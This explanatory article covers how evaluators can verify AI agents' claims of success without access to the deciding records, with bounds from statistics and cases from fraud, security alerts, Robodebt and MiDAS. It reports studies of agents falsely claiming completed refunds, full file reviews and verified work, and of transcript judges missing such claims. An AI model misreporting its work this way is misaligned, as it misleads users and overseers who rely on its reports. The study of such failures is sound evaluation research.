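# Verifying an AI system's outputs when the evaluator cannot see the records that decide them

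## When is an evaluator unable to tell whether an AI's output is right?

AI agents are programs built around a language model that can use other software to do things like look up orders, change bookings and send payments. When an agent finishes a task, it reports the result in words, and someone has to decide whether to believe the report. For example, a customer asks for a refund and the agent writes "your refund has been processed". Whether that is true depends on an entry in a payment database, which the person reviewing the conversation may be unable to open.

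AI agents sometimes claim to have completed a task when the state of the system contradicts the claim. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and describes an airline agent that announced a "refund of $686 processed to your card" when the database had no record of one. The customer leaves satisfied, so nobody complains until much later. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed the research on agents up to August 2026 and counted an agent's success as verifiable only where someone can check it "by evidence outside the model's own narrative". They found that new ways for agents to act were better documented than ways to verify what the agents had done.

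The evaluator is whoever must accept, reject or score the output, which could be a manager, a paid rater or a second language model. Ground truth is the fact that makes the output right or wrong, such as whether a refund was made. The deciding record is the entry, file or system state that would establish that fact, and the record holder is the person or organisation that controls it, which might be the company itself or its bank. The evaluator usually gets a transcript instead of the deciding record. A transcript is all or part of the log of the agent's messages, its calls to software tools and the results of those calls. A transcript judge is a person or model that decides from the transcript without reading the deciding record.

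An evaluator can make two kinds of error. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) use "false pass" for accepting a task that the agent did not complete in time, and "false alarm" for failing to accept one that it did. The terms can also be applied to outputs in general. If the output is a report that a refund was issued, a false pass leaves the customer unpaid, while a false alarm wastes staff time or leads the company to pay twice.

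### Lack of access, and what can come with it

An evaluator may be unable to tell whether an AI's output is right when they see only some of the facts that decide it. This is called partial observability. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models it as a rule that assigns an observation to each state of the world, where several states can produce the same observation. For example, if the same cheerful message follows both a paid refund and an unpaid one, a reviewer who cannot open the payment database cannot tell whether the refund was paid.

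Evaluators can have more or less access to the records that decide whether an output is right. Orzechowski and colleagues rank five ways of accepting a task by how much the evaluator can see. From least to most, the evaluator relies on the agent's own word, alarms from the service, a transcript judge, a single reading of the service's state when the agent reports, or repeated readings of that state up to a deadline.

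Lacking the skill to interpret evidence is a different problem from lacking access to it. A reviewer may have the full database log but not know what the status codes mean, and a more capable evaluator helps with that. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave language-model judges the same answers with and without the source material behind them to measure how far capability can substitute for access. In one case, an assistant had retrieved three passages about house extensions and replied that they did not allow it to work out the cost of adding a second floor. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When given the passages, the same judge pointed to the price range in the first one.

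Over a whole collection of such answers, the most capable judge without the source scored 0.217 on F1, a measure that combines the share of real errors found with the share of complaints that are correct. A mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336, which is still poor, so access did not solve the skill problem. But on a second collection, where 0.5 is chance, the best judge without the source scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. The prices of these judges differed by a factor of ten or more.

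Sometimes an evaluator has to wait because the outcome is not yet settled. Orzechowski and colleagues studied a live storage service where copying a file between sites takes time even when every call succeeds. In some runs, they added a 35-second delay to a task with a 30-second deadline. The service accepted the call and looked healthy, but the file arrived too late. Even an evaluator with full access who checks when the agent reports sees only an unfinished transfer and learns little about how it will end. Refunds marked "pending" present the same problem.

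Some questions have no record that settles them. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, point out that developers of AI research agents would like to reward the agents when "the science got better", but no program or database can determine whether it did. Developers instead use proxies, such as whether the study ran to completion, but a study with a broken comparison can also run to completion.

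Several problems can arise when checking one benefits claim. The caseworker cannot open the employer's payroll. If the employer sends an extract, the caseworker may not understand its pay codes, and it may not yet include last month's wages. There may be no record anywhere of whether the claimant looked hard enough for work. Access to the payroll would solve only the first problem, but without it the others are harder to notice, because someone who never sees the record cannot tell whether the entry is missing, late or in an unfamiliar format.

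### The argument from identical evidence

Suppose the agent sends the same message, word for word, whether or not the refund went through, and the evaluator sees only that message. The evaluator's verdict can depend only on the message and perhaps on some randomness of its own (language models usually choose their words partly at random), which has no connection with the payment database. The evaluator therefore accepts the message with the same probability, p, whether it is true or false. It passes a share p of the false messages and rejects a share 1 − p of the true ones, so these two error rates always add up to 1. A stricter evaluator has a lower p, so it passes fewer false messages but rejects more true ones.

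If 70 of 1,000 identical refund messages are false, an evaluator that flags 200 of them, by any method, will catch 14 false ones on average. The other 186 flags are false alarms, and 56 false messages pass, for a total of 242 mistakes. The flagged messages are 7% false, the same rate as in the full set. An evaluator that accepts everything makes only 70 mistakes, so it can report 93% accuracy without detecting a single false message. A 7% rate is plausible. Advani sorted 9,876 runs of a simulated customer-service benchmark and found 616 false successes and 8,146 tasks that the agents really completed, so false successes made up about 7% of the two groups combined.

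*AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives the conditions under which the argument holds for an agent that requests an operation and gets an ambiguous reply, so that the operation may or may not have taken effect. Every observation so far must be identical in both cases, no side channel may reveal which case holds, and the agent's random choices must be independent of which case holds. Under those conditions, the agent must behave the same way in both cases. Retrying blindly duplicates the operation if it had already taken effect, and stopping leaves it undone if it had not. Reading the state first works in both cases.

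This argument does not depend on how capable the evaluator is. An experiment on agents deciding whether to act illustrates the point, and the same logic applies to evaluators. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation, and varied what the search tool returned. With a single matching reservation, three of the newest Claude and GPT models went ahead in 96 to 100% of runs. When there were two matching reservations but the search returned only the first, they went ahead in 93 to 100%. When the search also gave the total count of two, they never went ahead. These models used the count reliably when they had it, but could not tell without it that there was a second reservation.

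In a variation, Zhao and colleagues added a note to the search result that other reservations might also match. The three models then acted in under 15% of runs, whether there was one reservation or two. The note made them more cautious but no better at telling the two cases apart. In the terms above, it changed p. Telling an evaluator to be sceptical of refund messages would have the same effect.

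Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, analyze a reviewer who may accept, reject or abstain in two cases that look identical to the reviewer. Accepting is wrong in one case and rejecting is wrong in the other. If the reviewer abstains with probability r, the chances of accepting and rejecting add up to 1 − r, so the error rate is at least (1 − r)/2 in at least one case. Abstaining reduces errors because the reviewer gives fewer verdicts. A reviewer who abstains 20% of the time is still wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two cases.

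The missing fact may also be a rule. Waks and Glocker imagine a research package that lacks a certain file. The package fails if the approved study plan requires the file and passes if the plan makes it optional, so a reviewer who can't see the plan can't tell which verdict is right. A refund can be wrong in the same way, if the money did move but company policy forbade it. Waks and Glocker also gave eighteen language-model judges a small set of study packages with planted faults. At least 16 judges flagged the fault when it was a contradiction inside the package, but only one or two did when something required was absent. The prompt told the judges to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, and they did so in most of the cases they failed to flag, which seems to be the right response. Because the set was tiny and the researchers planted the faults themselves, the contrast is suggestive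 at best.

### When the evidence differs a little

Real transcripts of false and true successes are seldom identical. On Advani's benchmark, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs ranked a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one about 83% of the time. The useful question is therefore how much an evaluator can learn from limited differences in the evidence.

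Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the evidence an evaluator sees differs between right and wrong outputs. A feature of the evidence, such as a phrase, a confirmation number or some combination of the two, may appear at different rates with right and wrong outputs. TV is the largest difference in rates across all possible features. It is 0 when right and wrong outputs produce evidence with the same distribution and 1 when their evidence never overlaps.

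The bound follows quickly. "The evaluator accepts this" is itself a feature of the evidence, so the acceptance rate for right outputs can exceed the acceptance rate for wrong ones by at most TV. Rearranging, the false-alarm rate plus the false-pass rate is at least 1 − TV. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, state it in this form for agents that write their own tests. If right and wrong outputs are equally common, the overall error rate is the average of the two rates, and so:

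minimum error = (1 − TV)/2

Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, derives the evaluator's minimum error exactly. An evaluator reaches this minimum by accepting an output whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a right output than a wrong one. When the total variation distance (TV) between the evidence from right outputs and the evidence from wrong ones is 0, the minimum error is one half, the same as a coin toss. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) show that any test must sometimes err unless the two kinds of evidence have essentially no overlap.

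Suppose a confirmation number appears in 90% of true refund messages and 60% of false ones, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance between true and false messages is then 0.3. With equal numbers of each, the minimum error is 35%, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin flip. An evaluator reaches that minimum by accepting every message with a number and rejecting the rest, which rejects 10% of true messages and accepts 60% of false ones.

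If only 70 of 1,000 messages are false, the same rule rejects 93 true messages and passes 42 false ones. That makes 135 mistakes, compared with 70 from accepting everything. Nielsen's version of the formula for unequal shares gives a minimum error of exactly 7%, so the signal, though real, cannot improve on the accuracy of accepting everything. It is still useful for choosing which messages to check. The 121 messages without a number include 28 of the 70 false ones, so a clerk who could look up 121 refunds would find 28 false messages by checking these, compared with 8 or 9 in a random pick. Rejecting all 121 without checking is also worthwhile if passing a false message does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as rejecting a true one.

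Skill matters again here, since a weak evaluator may overlook the confirmation number and have an error rate above the bound, while a strong one can reach the bound but not go below it. Reworking the evidence does not lower the bound either. Nielsen and Sun (2018), in *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures*, prove that lumping observations into coarser categories never increases total variation distance (TV). A summary made from the transcript alone can be quicker to read, but it cannot contain a distinction that the transcript lacked, and it may lose the detail that mattered.

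### What can improve on the limit

The bound applies when the evidence and the agent's behaviour are fixed and the evaluator must give a verdict on each output. To do better, the evaluator has to change one of these conditions.

Guo and colleagues note that extra evidence helps only to the extent that it makes the two cases easier to tell apart. A second or longer assurance from the agent adds nothing if it would read the same when the refund failed. A line from the payment database or a statement from the bank would help, because either would differ between the two cases.

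The agent's behaviour is less fixed than the formula suggests. The messages are identical because the agent writes the same thing after a failure as after a success. If it has reason to write "I could not confirm the refund" when the payment fails, it makes fewer false claims, and its messages start to help an evaluator tell failure from success. Agents sometimes do this already. Of the 1,730 failed runs in Advani's collection, 753 ended with the agent admitting that it could not finish or handing the customer over to a person, and an evaluator can spot those without a database.

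The evaluator can also estimate how often the agent is wrong instead of judging each output. Lang and colleagues observe that a person who knew exactly how an agent behaves and how its environment responds could work out its average performance without observing any particular run. Nobody has that knowledge in practice, so the estimate has to come from outcomes. Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated agent updates, each with one safe and one harmful update. The approval records were identical within each pair, so no reviewer could use them to tell the two updates apart. A monitor that then received up to 20,000 later outcomes per update classified all 544 updates correctly by their criterion. In harder settings, with rarer groups or harm rates closer to the permitted threshold, it often remained undecided. An error rate also doesn't show which outputs are wrong, so a company that learns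 that about 7% of its refund messages are false may still not know which customers to pay.

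## Where are the deciding records in fraud, benefits and security work?

A company can find out which customers are still waiting for a refund by checking its own payment database or asking its payment provider to check. In other kinds of work, the deciding record may belong to someone else, or it may not exist until months after the evaluator has to give a verdict. The table compares four settings where organisations use automated systems to make or check decisions.

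| Setting | Output to judge | What the evaluator usually sees | Deciding record | Who holds it | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | "This payment is genuine" | Amount, merchant, device, location, past spending | The cardholder's word on whether they agreed to the payment, and any dispute file | Cardholder and the bank that issued the card | Days to months later, and only if the cardholder objects |
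| Benefit eligibility | "This claimant received too much" | Declared income, plus wage totals for a quarter or a year | Payroll entries for each pay period | Employer, and the claimant if they kept their payslips | After each payday, but often slow to obtain |
| Security alerts | "This alert is harmless" | Log entries, reputations of internet addresses, device lists | An approval for planned work, an employee's confirmation, or traces of an intruder | IT department, employee, or whoever investigates the machine | Before the event for planned work, and sometimes never for an intrusion |
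| Agents in business software | "The refund went through" | The agent's message, perhaps with a transcript | An entry in the order or payment database | The company or its payment provider | Usually within seconds, or days if a bank has to settle the payment |

In the last row, the company's own access rules are the main reason the evaluator can't see the record. The company can usually give a reviewer or a checking program permission to read the database. A bank can't solve the card-fraud problem by changing permissions, because the deciding fact is whether the cardholder agreed to the payment, and the bank usually hasn't asked the cardholder when the payment is made.

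### Card fraud and chargebacks

A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment at the cardholder's request. The cardholder tells the card's issuing bank that they did not make a payment or that the goods never arrived. The issuing bank returns the money and recovers it from the merchant through the merchant's bank. The merchant can accept the loss or contest it with evidence such as a delivery signature, and if neither side concedes, the card network decides. Cardholders generally have about 120 days to start a dispute.

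Fraud teams treat chargebacks as the correct answers when they train and test detection systems, because they have nothing better. But chargebacks come late. Suppose a bank approves 100 fraudulent payments in a week and cardholders dispute 40 of them within a month. If the bank measures its system then, it will count the other 60 as correct approvals. If it waits longer, it will hear from victims who are slow to read their statements, but not from those who never notice the fraud.

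Legitimate payments can also be recorded as fraud, since some people dispute purchases they made, either because they don't recognise the merchant's name on the statement or because they want their money back. A payment that the bank declines can't lead to a chargeback, so there is no record that the decline was a mistake unless the customer complains. This is an example of selective labels, where true outcomes are known only for cases that an earlier decision allowed to be checked.

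### Security alerts and authorised work

Security software raises an alert when network activity matches a suspicious pattern. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) either close each alert or escalate it for deeper investigation. Most alerts are harmless, but *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so an analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may let the attack continue unnoticed.

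In security work, even complete logs can fail to show whether activity is malicious. If an administrator's account copies a customer database to a new server at 2 a.m., it could be a planned migration or a thief with a stolen password, and the log entries could be the same in both cases. A change ticket, the record in which an IT department approves work on its systems in advance, would show which it was. If someone logs in from an unfamiliar country, the deciding fact may be whether the employee is travelling, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the employee.

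Neither check is foolproof. A ticket shows that someone approved a migration, but the person using the account may not be the one assigned to it. An intruder who controls an employee's email can answer the security team's question, so phoning the employee is safer.

Suspicious but authorised activity is common enough to have its own label. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* call it a "benign true positive" and give the example of a penetration test, in which a company has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses. In *ADR* (2026), which describes a deployed system for detecting security problems with companies' AI agents, analysts put 17% of the alerts they reviewed in a similar class, mostly because of internal security testing. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used a similar category for real alerts, and another, "undetermined", for alerts with too little evidence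 either way.

### How researchers decide which alert verdicts are correct

Researchers need to know the right verdicts to measure how well an AI system sorts alerts, and one way to get them is to stage an attack. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack, and gave AI agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts to investigate. They labelled the 225 alerts that matched notes on what the attackers had done as attacks, and the other 1,022 as benign. The agents could search the logs but could not see the labels. They tested agents organised in five common ways, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. These agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

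Much of this came from a lack of skill rather than a lack of access. All five approaches had the same search tools, and the best one caught only about 60% of the 225 attacks, but 199 of the attacks were caught by at least one approach. The agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign of safety. One approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.

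The researchers then built a system on the same model in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third demands stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. This system missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%). Only three attack alerts in the sample had log lines identical to harmless ones elsewhere in the recording, apart from time stamps and process numbers, and the system missed all three. That fits the argument from identical evidence, although the surrounding activity might still have distinguished these alerts from the harmless ones.

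Staged attacks give unusually trustworthy labels because there are notes on what the attackers did, but those labels do not cover the hardest cases. Tsegai and colleagues say that change records and approved maintenance can settle an ambiguous event, but none of the agents' search tools returned either. If a company had hired the same attackers to test its defences, the right verdicts might have been different even though the logs would have been the same.

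The sample also makes attacks easy to recognise for anyone who has seen the labels. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught more attacks than the three-agent system did, with no false alarms. This would be much less useful on a live network, where broken links and mistyped addresses set off the same kind of rule. The three-agent system did well on a second staged scenario with different attacks, missing one of about 20, but how it would do on a live network is unknown.

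Other researchers take the analysts' own decisions as correct. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tested agents on real alerts from a large company and used the analysts' everyday decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts as labels. They acknowledge that these labels reflect the company's own tolerance for risk "rather than a universal ground truth", and that two analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently. The right answer can also change over time. Once the company blocks a hostile address at the edge of its network, analysts may start dismissing alerts they used to escalate.

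For three of four kinds of alert, the system that Chen and colleagues built escalated every later alert that the analysts had escalated. For the fourth kind, it escalated about 81% of them. These figures measure agreement with the analysts, so if the analysts had dismissed a real intrusion, a system that also dismissed it would have been marked correct.

Agreement is even harder to interpret when analysts have read the AI's verdict before giving their own. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an assistant for a university's security centre that investigated an alert and drafted a report. Over three months, six analysts used it on 108 tickets of their own choosing and closed 72 of them (67%) with the same verdict as the draft. The researchers acknowledge that the assistant's reasoning influenced the analysts, so they were not independent judges of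 its accuracy. The match rate may therefore overstate the assistant's accuracy, but the assistant may also have been right in some cases where the analysts overruled it.

The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were triggered by a type of web address that makes a computer on a private network reachable from outside. Such an address looks suspicious on its own, but students at this university run their own devices and routinely make them reachable this way. The analysts knew this, and the assistant had no tool for finding it out. On 12 other occasions, analysts had to fill in details such as the device or its user by hand because the assistant's lookups had returned nothing.

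In seven cases the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues attributed one of these to a clear error by the assistant and thought either verdict was reasonable in the other six. In four of those six, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so part of the disagreement was over whether a failed attack should count as malicious, which no log entry could settle.

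Analysts also wanted to see the records for themselves. The first version of the assistant reported its lookups as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in about four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Separate software captured the screenshots, so the language model could not fabricate them as it could text. In the last four weeks, analysts used the assistant on about 48% of tickets, though later changes to the report layout may explain some of the increase.

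### Robodebt

People on benefits in Australia declare their earnings each fortnight, and the government reduces their payment if they earn more. Checking whether someone was overpaid therefore requires knowing what they earned in particular fortnights. From 2015 to 2019, the government tried to work out overpayments from annual figures, through a debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. It later set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023).

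The scheme matched old benefit records against Australian tax returns, which gave a person's earnings for a whole financial year. Where the two sources disagreed, the scheme could divide the annual figure evenly across the year and treat the average as the person's income in every fortnight. It then calculated a debt from the difference between this average and what the person had declared while on benefits.

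Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses their job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully declaring zero income each time. Their income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore finds A$1,000 of undeclared income in each benefit fortnight, or A$13,000 in total, when the true figure is zero. The debt would be the amount of benefits the government would have withheld from someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight.

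A second person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefits for the second half and declared no earnings, so this person did hide A$13,000. Both people have the same annual total and the same declarations, so no analysis of those two records can distinguish one person from the other. The employer's payroll can, because it shows the pay for each fortnight.

Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay is steady all year, but very few benefit recipients with earnings have steady pay. In an article for The Conversation, an expert who analysed benefit data for the inquiry reported that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5% on Newstart, the main unemployment payment, and 5 to 10% on parenting payments. Among people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed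 from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

Deanna Amato's case closely resembled the worked example. She had worked full-time for half the financial year, then claimed a student payment while she studied. The scheme averaged her wages over the whole year. She brought a test case in 2019, which led the government to admit the scheme was unlawful.

Officials could still have used a mismatch with the tax data to choose whose payroll to check. Instead, the scheme cut back on human investigation and left recipients to find the evidence. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that told people to check the tax figures and submit payslips and bank statements online, without explaining how the debt had arisen. For some periods the letters gave no phone number. The inquiry also heard that the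 benefits office refused to review debts without these documents. The scheme covered earnings as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed payslips that were at least five years old. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, staff guidance from the benefits agency Services Australia, confirms that the agency used averaging where differences remained unexplained. A person who had thrown away their payslips could therefore end up with a debt they did not owe.

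The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with social security law. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for an inquiry, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

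The Royal Commission recommended that agencies open the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts, and that a body have the power to audit such decisions. Outside experts might well have stopped Robodebt early, since anyone who reads the formula can see the flaw. They would still have needed payroll data to work out what any particular person owed.

### MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment insurance. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. The system flagged 53,633 cases, according to *State review*, a report by the local radio station Michigan Public.

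The 93% error rate for which MiDAS is best known covers only cases that the computer decided by itself. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) distinguishes these cases, more than 20,000 of which the agency had reviewed in 2016, from roughly 28,000 others that the computer identified but in which staff played some part. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases involving staff. It upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

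Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, gives 93% as the error rate for the whole system. If the remaining cases in the second group were reversed at the same rate as those already reviewed, the overall reversal rate would be about two-thirds.

The gap between 93% and 47.5% doesn't necessarily measure the benefit of involving people, because the cases that reached staff may have been different to begin with. The agency's phrase "some level of staff involvement" could also cover anything from a full investigation to a glance. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the decisions were not upheld on review.

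Averaging was again the main reason for the reversals. In 72% of them, or about 4,900 cases, the agency had spread a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked during weeks when they claimed benefits. Someone who earned US$1,000 a week for six weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned about US$460 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven without work. Staff who saw only the quarterly total could not have spotted the error. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

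Some of the people the agency cleared may really have worked while claiming, because it reversed these cases unless an employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages, which was often difficult to get. So the 47.5% is better understood as the share of cases where the agency could not support its finding. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency obtained new information by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5% the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision. A phone call or a short wait might have prevented many of those mistakes.

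According to Carr, people lost wages, tax refunds and in some cases their homes because of the automated fraud findings, and when claimants challenged the findings, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. In January 2024 a court approved a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The agency had stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015, and its staff now make every decision, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information.

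### What carries over to language models

Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, so their error rates don't show how often a language model would be wrong. But a language model couldn't work out a claimant's fortnightly pay from an annual total of A$26,000 and a string of declarations of zero income either. It might detect that both honest and dishonest claimants could have produced those figures and generate a request for payslips, which a formula won't do unless someone builds that in. It might also generate a fluent explanation of why the claimant owes money, which a claimant or caseworker could find harder to challenge than a crude division by 26.

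A language model's errors may also be harder to trace than a fixed rule's. They can vary with the wording of a file, so a reviewer who finds one learns less about the others. A fixed rule makes the same mistake in every similar case, so one good test case can end a whole scheme, as Amato's helped to do.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the record never arrives. Under Robodebt, missing payslips counted against the recipient, while in Michigan's later review a missing wage breakdown counted in the claimant's favour. The agencies lacked much the same payroll data but reached opposite results because they put the burden of proof on different parties. An agency that gives this work to a language model has to make the same choice, however capable the model is.

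## Can a judge tell from the transcript that an agent's claim of success is false?

Reading thousands of transcripts takes people a long time, so companies and researchers often use a language model to judge them. The judge can miss a false claim because the transcript contains no evidence against it, or because the judge overlooks evidence that is there. A better judge or better instructions can help only when the transcript contains the evidence, but published failure rates often count both kinds of miss together.

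### How often agents claim success falsely

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) counted false claims that could be checked against the agent's own log. They asked agents built on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review every file in a folder, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each folder's files fitted within every model's context window. A program then checked the logs and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

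In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed a complete review in its final report. It didn't mention the gap in another 213 and admitted it in 152. Claude Opus 5 claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap in 59% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of the twelve models, while one version of GPT-5.6 did so in 96%. Only 366 runs covered every file, so more than half of the claims of a complete review were false, even if the agent made that claim in all 366.

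Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. These rates would probably be lower on shorter jobs, because the researchers chose large folders after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

False claims are also common in ordinary software work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared a sample of 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers with the logs of the preceding work. In 162 of the reports (37.2%), at least one claim was contradicted or unsupported by the log. That figure includes reports that got a detail wrong about work that went well, so it doesn't measure how often agents falsely claimed success. For example, one agent created four new to-do files and reported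 14 pending items when there were 10.

The same researchers also collected claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of the 339 they could classify, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the developer still didn't have the change they were waiting for. A report like this is hard to doubt because the tests and the upload were real.

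Agents can also check their work and still be wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, read all 45 failed runs of an agent built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a benchmark of hard command-line tasks. Thirty-five ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. The agent could not see the tests that would grade it, so it had to make up its own. Its claim would help an evaluator identify failures only if the agent's 18 successful runs ended differently.

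One task was to design a game-console chip whose video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent compared frame 40 of its chip's output with frame 60 of its own model of the console, found no difference and reported a perfect match. The grading program found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. When the surrounding software prompted the agent to check again, it repeated the same comparison for seven more turns. A judge reading the transcript would not have had the reference image either, but it could have noticed that the frame numbers didn't match. By Li and colleagues' count, the agent came across a discrepancy and explained it away in three of the 35 runs. In most of the others, a judge would have found little except checks that appeared to pass.

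### False success in customer service

Advani took the customer service runs, including the 616 false successes mentioned earlier, from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program marks each run as passed or failed by comparing the final state of the system with the state the task called for.

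Advani identified false successes by searching the closing message of each failed run for two lists of phrases. The first list contained claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been". The second contained admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A message with phrases from only the first list counted as a false success, and one with phrases from only the second counted as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither counted as ambiguous. A person read 200 of the messages labeled as false successes or honest failures and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

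| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns of the table are shares of the failed runs, and they also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview did so in 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but when it falsely claimed success, it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

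This labelling method does not check whether the specific claim in the message is true. Suppose an agent issues a refund that the shop's policy forbids and writes "your refund has been processed". The run fails and the message contains a completion phrase, so it counts as a false success, even though the agent did issue the refund. The output is still wrong, but a clerk who looked up the refund would find it and might approve the message. An unknown number of the 616 may be cases like this.

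### Does a customer who can check prevent false claims?

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, while in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can act on the records. Advani suggests that this may be why false success was so rare in telecom. This is plausible, because an agent can't easily claim to have fixed a phone when the customer has just said it still has no signal.

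The data don't establish it, though. Only one domain is of this kind, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two in ways besides who can check. Many of the completion phrases concern refunds, bookings and cancellations, so they may not match a false claim about a phone connection. That alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since counting every ambiguous telecom failure as a false success would only raise the share to about 21%.

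Handovers may matter more than customers' ability to check the agent's claims. Advani counted a transfer to a human as an honest failure, and honest failures made up 79% of the telecom total. If the phone company's agents were more willing to hand over cases they couldn't solve, the table would look the same even if no customer checked anything. Separating these explanations would require running the same tasks under the same instructions, with and without a customer who can check. Advani also treats the link between customer checking and honest failure as a hypothesis.

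### The older agents in AppWorld

Advani's second collection comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated personal apps, such as email, payments and music. When one of these agents finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database, so its claim doesn't have to be inferred from its phrasing. A separate program tests whether it did the task. Advani kept 1,879 failed runs from two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success". Two other designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani left them out.

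The share of success claims that are false is more useful to an evaluator. By Advani's counts, the two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of those claims were false, compared with about 7% in customer service. The AppWorld agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), so the 71% is weak evidence about agents in use now.

### How well transcript judges tell the difference

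Advani asked five language models to judge a sample of the customer-service runs and combined each verdict with the judge's stated confidence to get a suspicion score. The judges' performance was measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge scores two false successes at 0.8 and 0.3, and two true ones at 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a false and a true success, only 0.3 and 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are or on how high a suspicion score must be before someone checks the run.

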